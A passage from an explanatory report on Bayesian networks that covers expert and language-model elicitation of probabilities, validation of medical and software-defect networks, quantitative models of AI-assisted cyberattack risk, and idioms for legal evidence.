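Some of these differences may come from how the experts understood the questions rather than from what they believed about pigs. In one country, where the answers were unusually low, the experts said that the country had no swine fever, and a recording suggests that a translator may have reversed the questions, so that the experts gave the probability of not seeing the sign. The Dutch expert had worked on the network for two years and knew to treat any condition that a question left out as unknown, while the others may have assumed it was normal.

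The experts agreed much more about which probabilities should be higher. Of 29 who gave both numbers, 28 said that a pig with an infected upper airway is at least as likely to snivel as one without, but that comparison is very easy. In a harder task, 18 of 29 gave the expected order for four probabilities of tear marks, which depended on the pig's other infections. Random answers would give that order about one time in 24, so the result shows real shared knowledge, but the other eleven experts still departed from the expected order in at least one comparison. Van der Gaag and colleagues recommend asking experts to agree on an order before asking them for numbers.

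A network needs more than the correct order of its probabilities, because the strength of evidence depends on their ratio. The Dutch expert thought that 20% of pigs with an infected airway snivel and 1% of other pigs do, a ratio of 20. The other experts' averages were 74% and 30%, a ratio of about 2.5. Snivelling is evidence of infection under both sets of estimates, but if one pig in ten has an infected airway, a snivelling pig has a 69% chance of infection under the first set and 22% under the second.

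### Tuberculosis by Delphi

Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues (2016), in *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment*, describe the Delphi exercise on tuberculosis that preceded BARD. Eight health experts took part in the exercise, which aimed to build a network for deciding which migrants to Australia should be tested for the disease. The network had decision nodes for whether to test and whether to treat. Two rounds of questions covered the arrows and two more covered the probabilities, and fewer experts were active in the probability rounds.

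For the arrows, experts were asked whether each variable directly influences each other one.

Sorting the variables by time cut the possible questions from 56 to 34, because nobody had to consider whether a future infection causes a present one. Each yes counted as +1 and each no as −1, and an arrow was included if its total reached 3. The group made no major errors, but it left out the arrow from the testing decision to the test result. One expert reasoned that the decision doesn't change the result, overlooking that one possible result was "no test taken". The modellers added the arrow themselves.

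The tables had 138 rows, and the experts filled in 18, mostly best and worst cases. The modellers supplied the rest, mainly by interpolating between those cases. In the second round the experts' answers moved closer together on every question but one. They may have learned from one another or drifted towards the middle, and it is impossible to tell which from the study.

Nicholson and colleagues compared the Delphi network with a larger one that modellers had built by hand, and found very good agreement on most of the overall probabilities. But the probability that a migrant currently has active tuberculosis was 0.27% in the Delphi network and 0.004% in the other, nearly 70 times lower. The gap is small in percentage points, but it matters because active cases are the ones that spread the disease. Nobody checked either network against what happened to real migrants, so neither is known to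 be right.

### Language models as suppliers of probabilities

Since 2025 several teams have asked language models for the probabilities instead. Nafar, Venable and colleagues ran the largest test in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025). They took 80 published networks, gave each model the arrows and a description of every variable, and asked for the probability tables. They then measured how much each resulting network differed from the published one.

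Most of the language models tested did better than a table that gives every state the same probability. Asking about each state separately usually worked better than asking for a whole row of the table at once. The two larger reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The estimates were most useful in combination with a little data. Nafar and colleagues treat the model's answer as if it were a number of earlier observations, α, and add the real ones:

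probability = (α × model's estimate + observed count) / (α + total observations)

If the model's estimate is 20%, α is 10, and 5 of 10 real cases have the property, the result is (2 + 5) / 20 = 35%. In nine classification tasks with only ten real cases to learn from, combining the estimate with real cases in this way raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 for networks whose arrows were chosen by an algorithm. The score balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect. With the full data, the gain was not statistically significant.

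The 80 networks are public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. Some of the published tables also rest on expert judgement, so a model that matches them agrees with an expert but isn't necessarily accurate. Nafar and colleagues warn that doing better than equal probabilities doesn't make a model fit for medicine or industrial safety, and that its estimates there should only be a starting point.

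In a smaller test, *ChatGPT as a Subject Matter Expert* (2025), Perkusich and colleagues had ChatGPT fill in the probability tables of two air-surveillance networks and compared them with an expert's version. They report that more background information improved the results, and that the more complex tables needed repairs before their rows made sense. *ANCHOR* (2026) builds the network as well as taking its probabilities from a language model.

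Rahul and Chowdhury filled the tables of their Ayurveda network with a survey of 100 simulated patients, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The survey took 8,601 queries, two hours and about six dollars. They dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers, averaged the rest, generated 100,000 artificial cases from the network and re-estimated the tables from those cases. Re-estimating can't make the tables more accurate, because the artificial cases contain only what the network already assumed. The network's results matched seven of eleven predictions from health psychology, but Gemini's training data probably included the same theories. Rahul and Chowdhury acknowledge that they had no real customers to compare the network with.

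Like people, language models may rank risks correctly but misjudge their size. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a panel of experts simulated by one model ranked a set of risks as human experts did, but its estimates differed from theirs by about 13 percentage points on average and were generally higher.

### What the decimal places are worth

AgenaRisk can calculate a probability to any number of decimal places, but the estimates entered into it are usually less reliable than the calculation. Suppose engineers' estimates of how often testers find a fault ranged from 15% to 95%, as the vets' estimates did for tear marks. In the small component model, the probability of no faults after a clean test could then be anywhere from 79% to above 99.9%. At the costs given earlier, the buyer should reject the component at the low end of that range and accept it at the high end.

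Running the network at both ends of the experts' range takes little effort and is more useful to the buyer than another decimal place. The experts' disagreement matters for this decision only if the recommendation changes between the two runs. If it does, the disputed estimate is worth paying to improve, in this case by planting known faults in a component and counting how many the testers find. Judging by the Brazilian designs, ranking options usually requires less precision than checking one against a threshold, so a network with rough probability tables may be good enough for drawing up a shortlist of suppliers but not for certifying that one component is 95% likely to be safe.

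## Risk forecasts checked against outcomes

Checking the component buyer's 95% threshold would mean saving the network's forecasts, waiting ten years and counting how many of the accepted parts had failed. People who build networks for decisions seldom publish such checks. In *A comprehensive scoping review of Bayesian networks in healthcare*, Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2021) found that 94 of 123 papers on medical networks reported an accepted measure of accuracy, but only 6 showed that the network was accurate on data other than those used to build it.

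### Ranking and calibration

A set of forecasts ranks cases well if it tends to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out badly than to cases that turn out well. It is well calibrated if the probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 20 of every 100 cases with a forecast of 20% turn out badly. Forecasts can have either property without the other.

Suppose 16 of 100 injured patients develop a clotting disorder: 12 of the 20 who are bleeding heavily and 4 of the other 80. Two hypothetical networks both distinguish the groups but assign them different probabilities of the disorder.

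| | Bleeding heavily | Others | AUC | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60% | 5% | 0.83 | 0.086 | 0.36 |
| Network B | 90% | 40% | 0.83 | 0.202 | −0.50 |

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the forecasts rank patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disorder has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. There are 16 × 84 = 1,344 such pairs here. The patient with the disorder has the higher forecast in 912 of them and the same forecast in 400, so the AUC is (912 + 200) / 1,344 ≈ 0.83 for both networks.

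The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better. It depends on calibration as well as ranking. The skill score compares it with the Brier score of a forecast that gives every patient the overall rate, here 16%. A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, and a negative score means the forecasts were worse than using the overall rate. Network B has a negative skill score, although it ranks patients as well as network A.

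A hospital with too little plasma for everyone could use either network to decide who gets it first. If the threshold for treatment is a predicted risk above 30%, the hospital would select 20 patients using network A and all 100 using network B.

*Analysis of survival-related factors in patients with endometrial cancer* (2024) reports how a Bayesian network for predicting five-year survival after surgery performed on 104 new patients. The AUC was 0.849, which is good. The network classed 57 women as likely to die within five years, and 24 of them did. It classed the other 47 as survivors, and all of them survived. It was therefore right for 71 of the 104 women (68%), whereas predicting that everybody would survive would have been right for 80 (77%). Either the network's probabilities of death were too high or the cut-off for predicting a death was too low. Doctors might accept 33 false alarms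 to avoid missing any deaths, but they could not tell from the AUC that the network made this trade-off.

### Defects in Philips software

In *Predicting software defects in varying development lifecycles using Bayesian nets*, Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2006) tested a network meant to help managers decide when to stop testing a program and release it. From 116 consumer electronics projects that Philips finished between 2001 and 2004, they selected the 30 that had reliable data, had led to a commercial product, were of a size the network could handle, and still had key staff available to interview. The staff answered a questionnaire about the size of the program and the quality of the work, and the network predicted how many defects the testers had found. The team had developed the network at one centre and tested it at another, in Bangalore, with a different culture and way of working,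 which makes the test harder and more informative.

In the first trial, the predictions rose and fell with the actual defect counts (R² of 0.88) but were often far off. Fenton and colleagues traced much of the error to defects in older code. Many of the projects extended existing programs, and when nobody entered a figure for the old defects, the network used a default that was too high for small projects. The researchers added a stage to represent the old code and reran the forecasts. The table gives typical forecasts, calculated from the straight lines they fitted to the results.

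| Defects testers found | Typical forecast, initial trial | Typical forecast, final trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 276 | 178 |
| 1,000 | 781 | 959 |
| 2,000 | 1,342 | 1,826 |

After the change R² was 0.93, and Fenton and colleagues call the predictions outstanding. They are good for large projects, but a typical forecast for a project with 100 defects was still nearly 80% too high. The researchers also designed the change after seeing where the network had gone wrong on these same 30 projects, so the initial trial is the fairer test. The managers answered after their projects had ended, and someone who remembers many defects may rate the development work as poor for that reason. This would make the network look better than it would be in use. The trial also checked forecasts of how many defects testers found, while a manager deciding on a release wants to know how many they missed.

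Fenton and colleagues did not compare the network with a simpler model. Longer programs have more defects, so a formula based on length alone might also have achieved a high R². They expected a regression on the same data to fit fairly well, but objected that nobody would know whether it applied to other projects. That objection holds for a regression fitted to the 30 projects, but one fitted to older projects and then tested on these 30 would have been a fair comparison. Others can make such a comparison using Queen Mary University of London's *Dataset and Bayesian Net Model for Fenton et al*, which contains data on 31 projects at a consumer electronics company and the network that the team tested on them.

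### Clotting failure after serious injury

Some badly injured people soon develop trauma-induced coagulopathy, a condition in which the blood stops clotting properly. Perkins, Yet and colleagues studied 1,091 patients in *Early identification of Trauma-Induced Coagulopathy*. Of those with the condition, 54% died in hospital, compared with 5.5% of the rest. Early transfusion of plasma and other blood products helps patients with the condition but can harm those whose blood clots normally, and laboratory results arrive too late to guide the decision to transfuse.

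Perkins and colleagues took the network's arrows from medical literature on the causes of the condition, such as poor blood supply to the tissues and low body temperature. They learned the probabilities from data on 600 patients at the Royal London Hospital and ran the network in AgenaRisk. The network uses 14 pieces of information that doctors can get when they first examine a patient. They tested it on later patients at the same hospital and on patients in Oxford and Cologne.

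| Patients | Number | With the condition | AUC | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to build the network | 600 | 71 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Same hospital, later | 373 | 39 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Oxford and Cologne | 118 | 15 | 0.93 | 0.45 |

Models usually do worse on new patients than on those used to build them, but this one did not. Only 15 patients in Oxford and Cologne were affected, though, so the AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.

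The calibration was good but not perfect. Perkins and colleagues fitted a line relating forecasts to outcomes on the log-odds scale, where perfect forecasts would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. For the later London patients, the slope was 1.30 and the intercept 0.62. If both numbers come from the same line, a forecast of 10% was about right, but a forecast of 50% corresponded to a real risk of about 65%. The network therefore somewhat underestimated the risk for patients in the middle of the scale, where doctors most need help.

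The network also remained accurate when information was missing. Without any of the three blood gas measurements, the strongest single predictors, its AUC for the new patients fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. It did worse on patients with catastrophic head injuries and no other major injury, who made up more than 80% of the affected patients it missed. Researchers do not fully understand why such injuries disturb clotting, so the literature provided no mechanism to include in the network. The network also gave false alarms for some assault victims with minor injuries who had been exerting themselves to the limit, because extreme exercise changes the blood in much the same way as heavy bleeding.

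*Early Identification of Acute Traumatic Coagulopathy Using Clinical Prediction Tools* (2019), a systematic review, rated the network's study at low risk of bias but concluded that none of the tools for predicting the condition had been validated enough for wide use.

### The network beside the clinicians

A risk forecast is of little use to a doctor who can already make an equally good one. *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction* (Marsden, Perkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the trauma network with 51 expert clinicians at two air ambulance services in the south of England. In the first half of 2019, the clinicians estimated the risk for patients they were treating. The study analysed 184 assessments of 135 patients, 26 of whom developed the condition.

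The network's AUC was 0.87 and the clinicians' was 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The clinicians were much worse on calibration. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) system to augment clinical risk prediction*, an earlier abstract of the same study by Marsden, Perkins and colleagues, gives calibration figures of 0.37 for the network and −1.19 for the clinicians. These appear to be intercepts, and a negative intercept means that forecasts are too high. Treated as a uniform shift, −1.19 means that the clinicians' odds were about 3.3 times too high, so a patient with a real risk of 20% would have received an estimate of about 45%. The clinicians' skill score was 0.00, against 0.34 for the network, so although they ranked patients well, their probabilities were no more accurate overall than a forecast of 19% for every patient.

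The clinicians may have tended to give high estimates because missing a bleeding patient is worse than raising a false alarm. That caution would be sensible when deciding how to act, but it mixes the probability of bleeding with the harm of being wrong, and an influence diagram represents the two separately.

Clinicians' AUC was 0.88 when they saw the network's output and 0.83 when they did not, though the margins of error overlap widely. The abstract concluded that such systems can improve human predictions, while the 2025 paper more cautiously reports "potential for improvement". Neither publication reports whether the forecasts changed anybody's treatment or survival. *Our collaboration on pioneering AI research to predict life-threatening bleeding*, from Air Ambulance Kent Surrey Sussex, one of the two services, describes the study as groundwork for larger trials and later routine use.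 Perkins and colleagues began collecting their cases in 2007.

### A rival with five items

*Development and validation of the tic score for early detection* (Brac, Levrat and colleagues, 2024) uses logistic regression to make a score for the same condition, simple enough for a doctor to add up without a computer. The paper uses data from 3,489 patients at three French trauma centres.

| Finding | Points |
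|---|---|
| Haemoglobin below 11 g/dL | 3 |
| Heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure above 0.9 | 2 |
| Glasgow coma score below 9 | 2 |
| More than a litre of fluid before hospital | 1 |
| Norepinephrine (a drug that raises blood pressure) before hospital | 1 |

A score below 2 correctly ruled out the condition 93% of the time, and a score of 6 or more correctly predicted it 92% of the time. The remaining 29% of patients scored in between. The AUC was 0.82 overall and 0.93 in a group of 230 patients whose data the researchers had specially collected and checked. Brac and colleagues wrote that the Bayesian network performed about as well but was too complex to use when a patient arrives.

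The network's developers, Wohlgemut, Pisirir and colleagues, disagreed in *Bayesian networks may allow better performance and usability than logistic regression* (2024). They compared the network's AUC of 0.93 with 0.83 for the points score, and its Brier score of 0.06 with 0.115. They added that a network can give a forecast before all the information is in, while a points score needs every item.

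Those figures come from different patients, which makes the Brier comparison misleading. About 11% of the network's patients had the condition, compared with 22% of the French patients, and a forecast that always gives the overall rate gets a lower Brier score when the condition is rarer. That forecast would score about 0.10 on the network's patients and 0.17 on the French patients. Relative to that baseline, the five-item score has a skill of about 0.33. The network's skill was between 0.40 and 0.48 in hospital and 0.34 in the air ambulance study, so its lead is much smaller than in the raw scores.

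The network's lead over the French score also depends on when the doctor needs an answer. Wohlgemut and colleagues report that in a small trial in their emergency department, the network's AUC was 0.77 within seconds of a patient's arrival, 0.84 within three minutes, and 0.87 once blood gas results came in after 6 to 15 minutes. The French score needs only a bedside haemoglobin test and facts the ambulance crew already knows. Nobody seems to have tested both on the same patients. On this evidence, the network is probably somewhat more accurate when the information is complete, but may have no advantage in the first minute.

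Even a direct comparison would not show whether the network's structure improves its forecasts. Wohlgemut and colleagues criticise the score for reducing continuous measurements to yes or no, which wastes information, but regression does not require this. The fair comparison would be with a regression fitted to the same 600 patients, using all 14 measurements and keeping continuous values as they are. Perkins and colleagues instead compared their network with each measurement on its own, and discussed three older scores built on other patients. The older scores do look weaker. In *Development and validation of a prehospital prediction model for acute traumatic coagulopathy*, two of them, PACT and COAST, reached AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70.

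### Why hospitals do not use them

The trauma network progressed further than most. Kyrimi and colleagues reviewed 123 papers from 2012 to 2018, of which 82% described a clinical benefit that the network might bring. Twelve proposed a user interface, but only one of those evaluated it. Three included a small study of whether the network could affect clinical decisions. None reported a trial of its effect in longer-term use, and the reviewers found no sign that any network was in clinical use. Only seven papers printed all of the network's probabilities, so other hospitals could not easily have adopted most of the networks.

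The same group looked for the reasons in Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, which covers 116 of the papers. The obstacles that the papers mention fall into six groups:

- poor or missing data, often because hospitals store records in different ways;
- clinicians' resistance to new technology, especially if it interrupts their work or challenges their autonomy;
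- networks that clinicians do not find credible;
- no demonstrated effect on care;
- predictions that are not accurate enough;
- no evidence that the network works on other patients.

These opinions come from people who built networks, few of whom discussed obstacles. Nobody asked hospitals why they had turned a network down. The review's counts suggest a simpler explanation for many cases. If nobody has tested a network on patients from another hospital or studied its effect on decisions, a cautious hospital has little reason to adopt it, however open-minded its doctors are.

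Norman Fenton, whose company sells AgenaRisk, is among the reviewers in both papers. He had nothing to gain from finding that nobody used medical networks, which makes the result more believable. But the searches covered academic papers, and Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use networks without publishing anything. They mention signs that Babylon, a digital health company, was using networks in its research, and that Hugin's customers might be using medical systems.

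Other kinds of medical AI also show a gap between publication and use, so we can learn little about Bayesian networks in particular from it. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (2025) brought together 34 systematic reviews and found none with evidence of real-world deployment. The reviews reported ranking measures, with AUCs from about 0.54 to 0.99, but seldom reported calibration.

### What the makers report

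Outside medicine, most of the evidence about benefits comes from people who sell or develop the software. Queen Mary University of London's *Causal Bayesian reasoning in critical decision making* reports that a leading wireless and broadband company told Agena it saved more than $5 million a year by using AgenaRisk to calculate the reliability of new electronic products and improve their quality. The page, which comes from the research group behind the software, doesn't name the company or explain how it worked out the saving or what it would have done without the network. Satisfied customers are more likely to write to a supplier than those who gave up, so one such message would be unsurprising even if most users had gained nothing.

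According to the same page, the software has 8,000 registered users, several hundred of them commercial users with paid licences, and an international bank routinely uses the group's models to find risks in maintenance projects. This is better evidence, because firms rarely keep paying for software they find useless. It shows that businesses use the networks, whereas the medical reviews could not show that hospitals do. But a firm can value a network for organising its discussions of risk even if the probabilities are poor.

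Queen Mary University of London also mentions a website where a former doctoral student published weekly forecasts of English Premier League football matches, using what the group calls "bookie beating" models. The page gives no results, but this claim is much easier to check than the $5 million because the forecasts were public, every match has a result, and bookmakers' odds provide a strong rival forecast for the same games.

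## Modelling the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Nobody has a reliable figure for the damage that attackers do with the help of AI, because victims often keep quiet and attackers rarely publish their failures. Any estimate therefore has to rest mainly on judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian networks to make such estimates for nine kinds of attack. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, led the project.

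AI companies usually test what a system can do and add safeguards once it passes a set level. These tests measure ability rather than harm. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies asks for risk modelling by "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define these methods.

### Four factors and a chain of steps

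Each network covers one combination of attacker, target and method, from an amateur who diverts invoices by email to a state that steals missile designs. It calculates the expected harm in a year:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per successful attack

In an example with invented numbers, 200 ransomware gangs each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, so the expected harm is $250 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the expected harm would roughly double, because 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07.

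The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities of its steps. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics, such as getting into the victim's network, moving through it and taking data out. The attack fails if any step fails. Experts estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. They don't need to condition on the earlier steps separately, because an attack only reaches a step if all the earlier ones succeeded. A little help at every step can raise the overall probability a lot. In an attack with six steps, raising the probability of each step from 80% to 85% raises the probability of overall success from 26% to 38%.

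Nobody estimates how likely a step is to succeed after an earlier one has failed, because calculating the product of the probabilities doesn't require it. As a result, these networks can only be used to reason forwards, from an AI system's abilities to the resulting harm, whereas the component buyer's network could be used to reason from any observed variable to any other.

### How a test score enters

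Two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) represent the AI's hacking abilities. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) draws its tasks from 25 open-source systems whose owners pay people for reporting security flaws. Each benchmark is a variable with no parents, and its state is the hardest task the AI can solve. Arrows run from each benchmark to the factors it is meant to inform. For Cybench, these are mostly steps that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and for BountyBench, steps that involve breaking into real software.

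This requires ranking the tasks by difficulty. Cybench's tasks can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench has no such measure, so Murray and colleagues had language models rank its 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI agent had found the flaws ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, which add up to 113. The ranks of the easiest 14 tasks add up to 105, and a fifteenth would take the total past 113, so Murray and colleagues model the agent as able to solve exactly the easiest 14. The agent had actually solved only two of those, plus three harder tasks that the model assumes it cannot solve. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

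Experts then estimate, for example, how likely a gang is to get into a small firm's computer network if the gang's AI can solve every task up to a given level of difficulty. The Bayesian network for ransomware attacks on small firms has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert makes 50 estimates. The Bayesian network for email fraud also depends on the two benchmarks, although neither tests the ability to deceive people.

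### From estimates to a range

For each estimate, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Software fits a curve to these answers. It then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Drawing all the values from one expert each time preserves the connections between that person's opinions, since someone who expects many new attackers may also expect them to do more damage.

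The result is a range of values for expected harm. The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average, but not how much the damage could vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues note that decision makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount, which would require separate estimates of rare disasters.

For quantities such as the number of gangs, the average of the fitted curve is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. If the three values are 100, 200 and 600, the average is 250. This is higher than the best guess because the highest value is further from the best guess than the lowest value is.

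### Seven increases and two decreases

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine networks. For the others, Murray and colleagues used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, which played the roles of five security experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for email fraud, the scenario that the benchmarks fit worst. Expected harm was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

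Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools can mislead their users and get in the way, which is possible, but part of the fall is an artefact. Suppose the baseline number of gangs has the range above, with an average of 250. An estimator who thinks AI makes no difference might keep the best guess of 200 but give a range of 150 to 250. The average is then 200, and the network shows a 20% fall even though the estimator predicted no change. If the number of attempts and the harm per attack also fell by 20% in this way, expected harm would drop by about half. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This difference in ranges probably also made some of the seven increases too small.

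### Human and simulated experts

For the small-firm ransomware network, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study with a discussion between the rounds. The experts disagreed far more about quantities than probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Some argued that AI would not create many new gangs, because the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business is being accepted by an established group rather than technical skill. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size.

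The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm were each 60% lower, the total would be about 16 times lower. The humans' estimates of the overall increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely and gave narrower ranges, especially for highly capable AI. Some of their answers were inconsistent, because they estimated that an AI that could solve harder tasks would help less.

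*Scalable Delphi*, first published in February 2026, tested simulated panels against known answers. Each panel saw how other AI systems had scored on a security benchmark and predicted the score of a system the researchers had left out. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other scores was off by 12 to 20. Their predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. But the true score fell within the range a simulated expert called plausible only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

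This is good evidence that language models can estimate a figure when similar figures are known, but much weaker evidence that they can predict how many criminals will take up ransomware, for which there are no such figures.

The researchers also repeated the ransomware study. Their panels again came close to the humans on probabilities and differed on quantities, but this time Claude Opus 4.1 expected larger increases in attackers and attempts than the humans did, at least for the more capable AI. Simulated experts therefore do not always give lower estimates than humans. The two studies are not exactly alike, because this comparison used medians, which a few very high human answers affect less than they affect averages. Changing the language model also mattered more than changing the character it played. Before seeing one another's answers, different characters on the same model differed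 by 2.4 points and the same character on different models differed by 4.8, so five characters played by one model are probably much less informative than five experts.

### What happened to the benchmarks

Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks that AI had not yet mastered, so that they could use the networks to forecast risk. Cybench stopped meeting this requirement about two months after they published. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks Anthropic ran, but Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 100%. Anthropic now considers the benchmark saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes strong systems from stronger ones. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's warning that tests meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months".

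BountyBench, by contrast, lacks recent scores. Its public leaderboard was already out of date in 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page lists ten AI agents, the same number as in the original test. Anyone running the networks today should set Cybench to its highest level but has no comparable figure for BountyBench. Leaving BountyBench at its 2025 level would describe an AI that solves every puzzle but rarely finds a flaw in real software, which is almost certainly wrong.

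The networks also stop responding to further progress when an input is saturated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that two AI systems of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. The scores therefore did not show that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. A network that relied on Cybench alone would give the same expected harm for both. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests in which defenders fight back. But a new benchmark would need new estimates, because every existing estimate refers to particular tasks. Collecting them from human experts takes weeks or months, which is a practical reason to use simulated experts despite their faults.

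The networks assume that attackers can use the AI without safeguards, and this has become more realistic. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 that anyone can download, performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the institute's narrow hacking tasks. Attackers can therefore get roughly the level of skill that saturated Cybench without bypassing a company's controls.

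### Explicit numbers and false precision

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that numbers are worth publishing even when they are uncertain, because people can check them. A network's prediction that damage will rise tenfold is much easier to refute than a prediction that it will rise "significantly", and if the number is wrong, somebody can find out why. Separate numbers for each factor also let critics see exactly where they disagree.

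*Scalable Delphi* describes a misunderstanding that numerical estimates revealed and a verbal estimate of "large ransoms" would have hidden. The simulated experts gave ransom figures below even the baseline for attacks without AI. Their briefing put the chance that a victim pays at 30% and the typical payment at $550,000. Most had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median at every level.

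Checking the total against real events is much harder than this argument suggests, because ransom payments can change a great deal from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and sources disagree about past losses. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts real AI-assisted attacks by the same MITRE tactics that the networks use. Such records could show whether AI helps at the predicted steps, but estimating a success rate also requires counting failed attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) still called for a shared database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity.

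At the workshop of 22 experts that Jackson and colleagues report on, participants feared that detailed models built on poor data give "a false sense of accuracy". Most current models treat their factors as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten factors have 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating every relationship could add more uncertainty than it removes. The SaferAI networks capture some of these relationships by letting one benchmark score influence several steps. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when language models estimate the danger of language models.

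Participants suggested that many such models give only a lower bound on risk because they cover a small share of possible attacks. It is doubtful that the SaferAI networks give even a lower bound, because they also leave out new defences, which raises their estimates of harm, and nobody knows whether the missing attacks or the missing defences have the larger effect.

A LessWrong commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about the SaferAI method, guessed that security experts would do better if asked directly for the annual risk. Nobody seems to have tested this. Asking directly avoids multiplying errors, but it gives critics no component estimates to examine. Jackson and colleagues recommend running several models with different assumptions and looking for conclusions they share.

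Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and suggest using the results to set priorities, such as which defences to strengthen first. This is reasonable because the order of priorities can be right even if all the figures are wrong. But the narrow ranges from the simulated experts helped to turn increases into decreases, so a defender should check that the order stays the same with another language model or with human estimates before spending money based on it.

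## Networks for court evidence and safety arguments

The ransomware estimates concern thousands of attacks, but a court has to decide what happened on one occasion, and a safety regulator has to decide whether to trust one reactor or aircraft. Researchers have built Bayesian networks for both kinds of decision, mostly to find out whether a network can represent a real argument and what result it would give.

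### Idioms for court evidence

*A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Lagnado, 2012) proposed a small set of idioms for trials. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018) applied them to a real killing.

In the evidence accuracy idiom, a witness's statement has two parents: whether the claim is true and whether the witness is credible. A credible witness gets it right 99% of the time. A witness who isn't credible says yes half the time, whatever happened. If the witness has a 90% chance of being credible, then

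P(says yes | claim true) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 94.1%

P(says yes | claim false) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%

The statement therefore multiplies the odds of the claim by about 16, compared with 99 if the witness were certainly credible. If the witness has only a 30% chance of being credible, the factor falls to 1.8.

Another idiom makes motive and opportunity parents of guilt. Both are necessary, so the probability of guilt is zero if either is missing.

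The alibi idiom adds an arrow from guilt to the accuracy of the alibi, because a guilty defendant has more reason to lie or to ask a friend to lie. In an invented example, a friend would confirm an innocent defendant's alibi 95% of the time and a guilty defendant's 60% of the time, so the friend's confirmation favours innocence by only about 1.6 to 1. If a stranger would also confirm an innocent defendant's alibi 95% of the time, but a guilty defendant's only 5% of the time, the stranger's confirmation favours innocence by 19 to 1.

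If the defence names another suspect, the modeller needs a further idiom to exclude the possibility that both are guilty. This idiom adds a variable that requires exactly one of them to be guilty.

### The Simonshaven case

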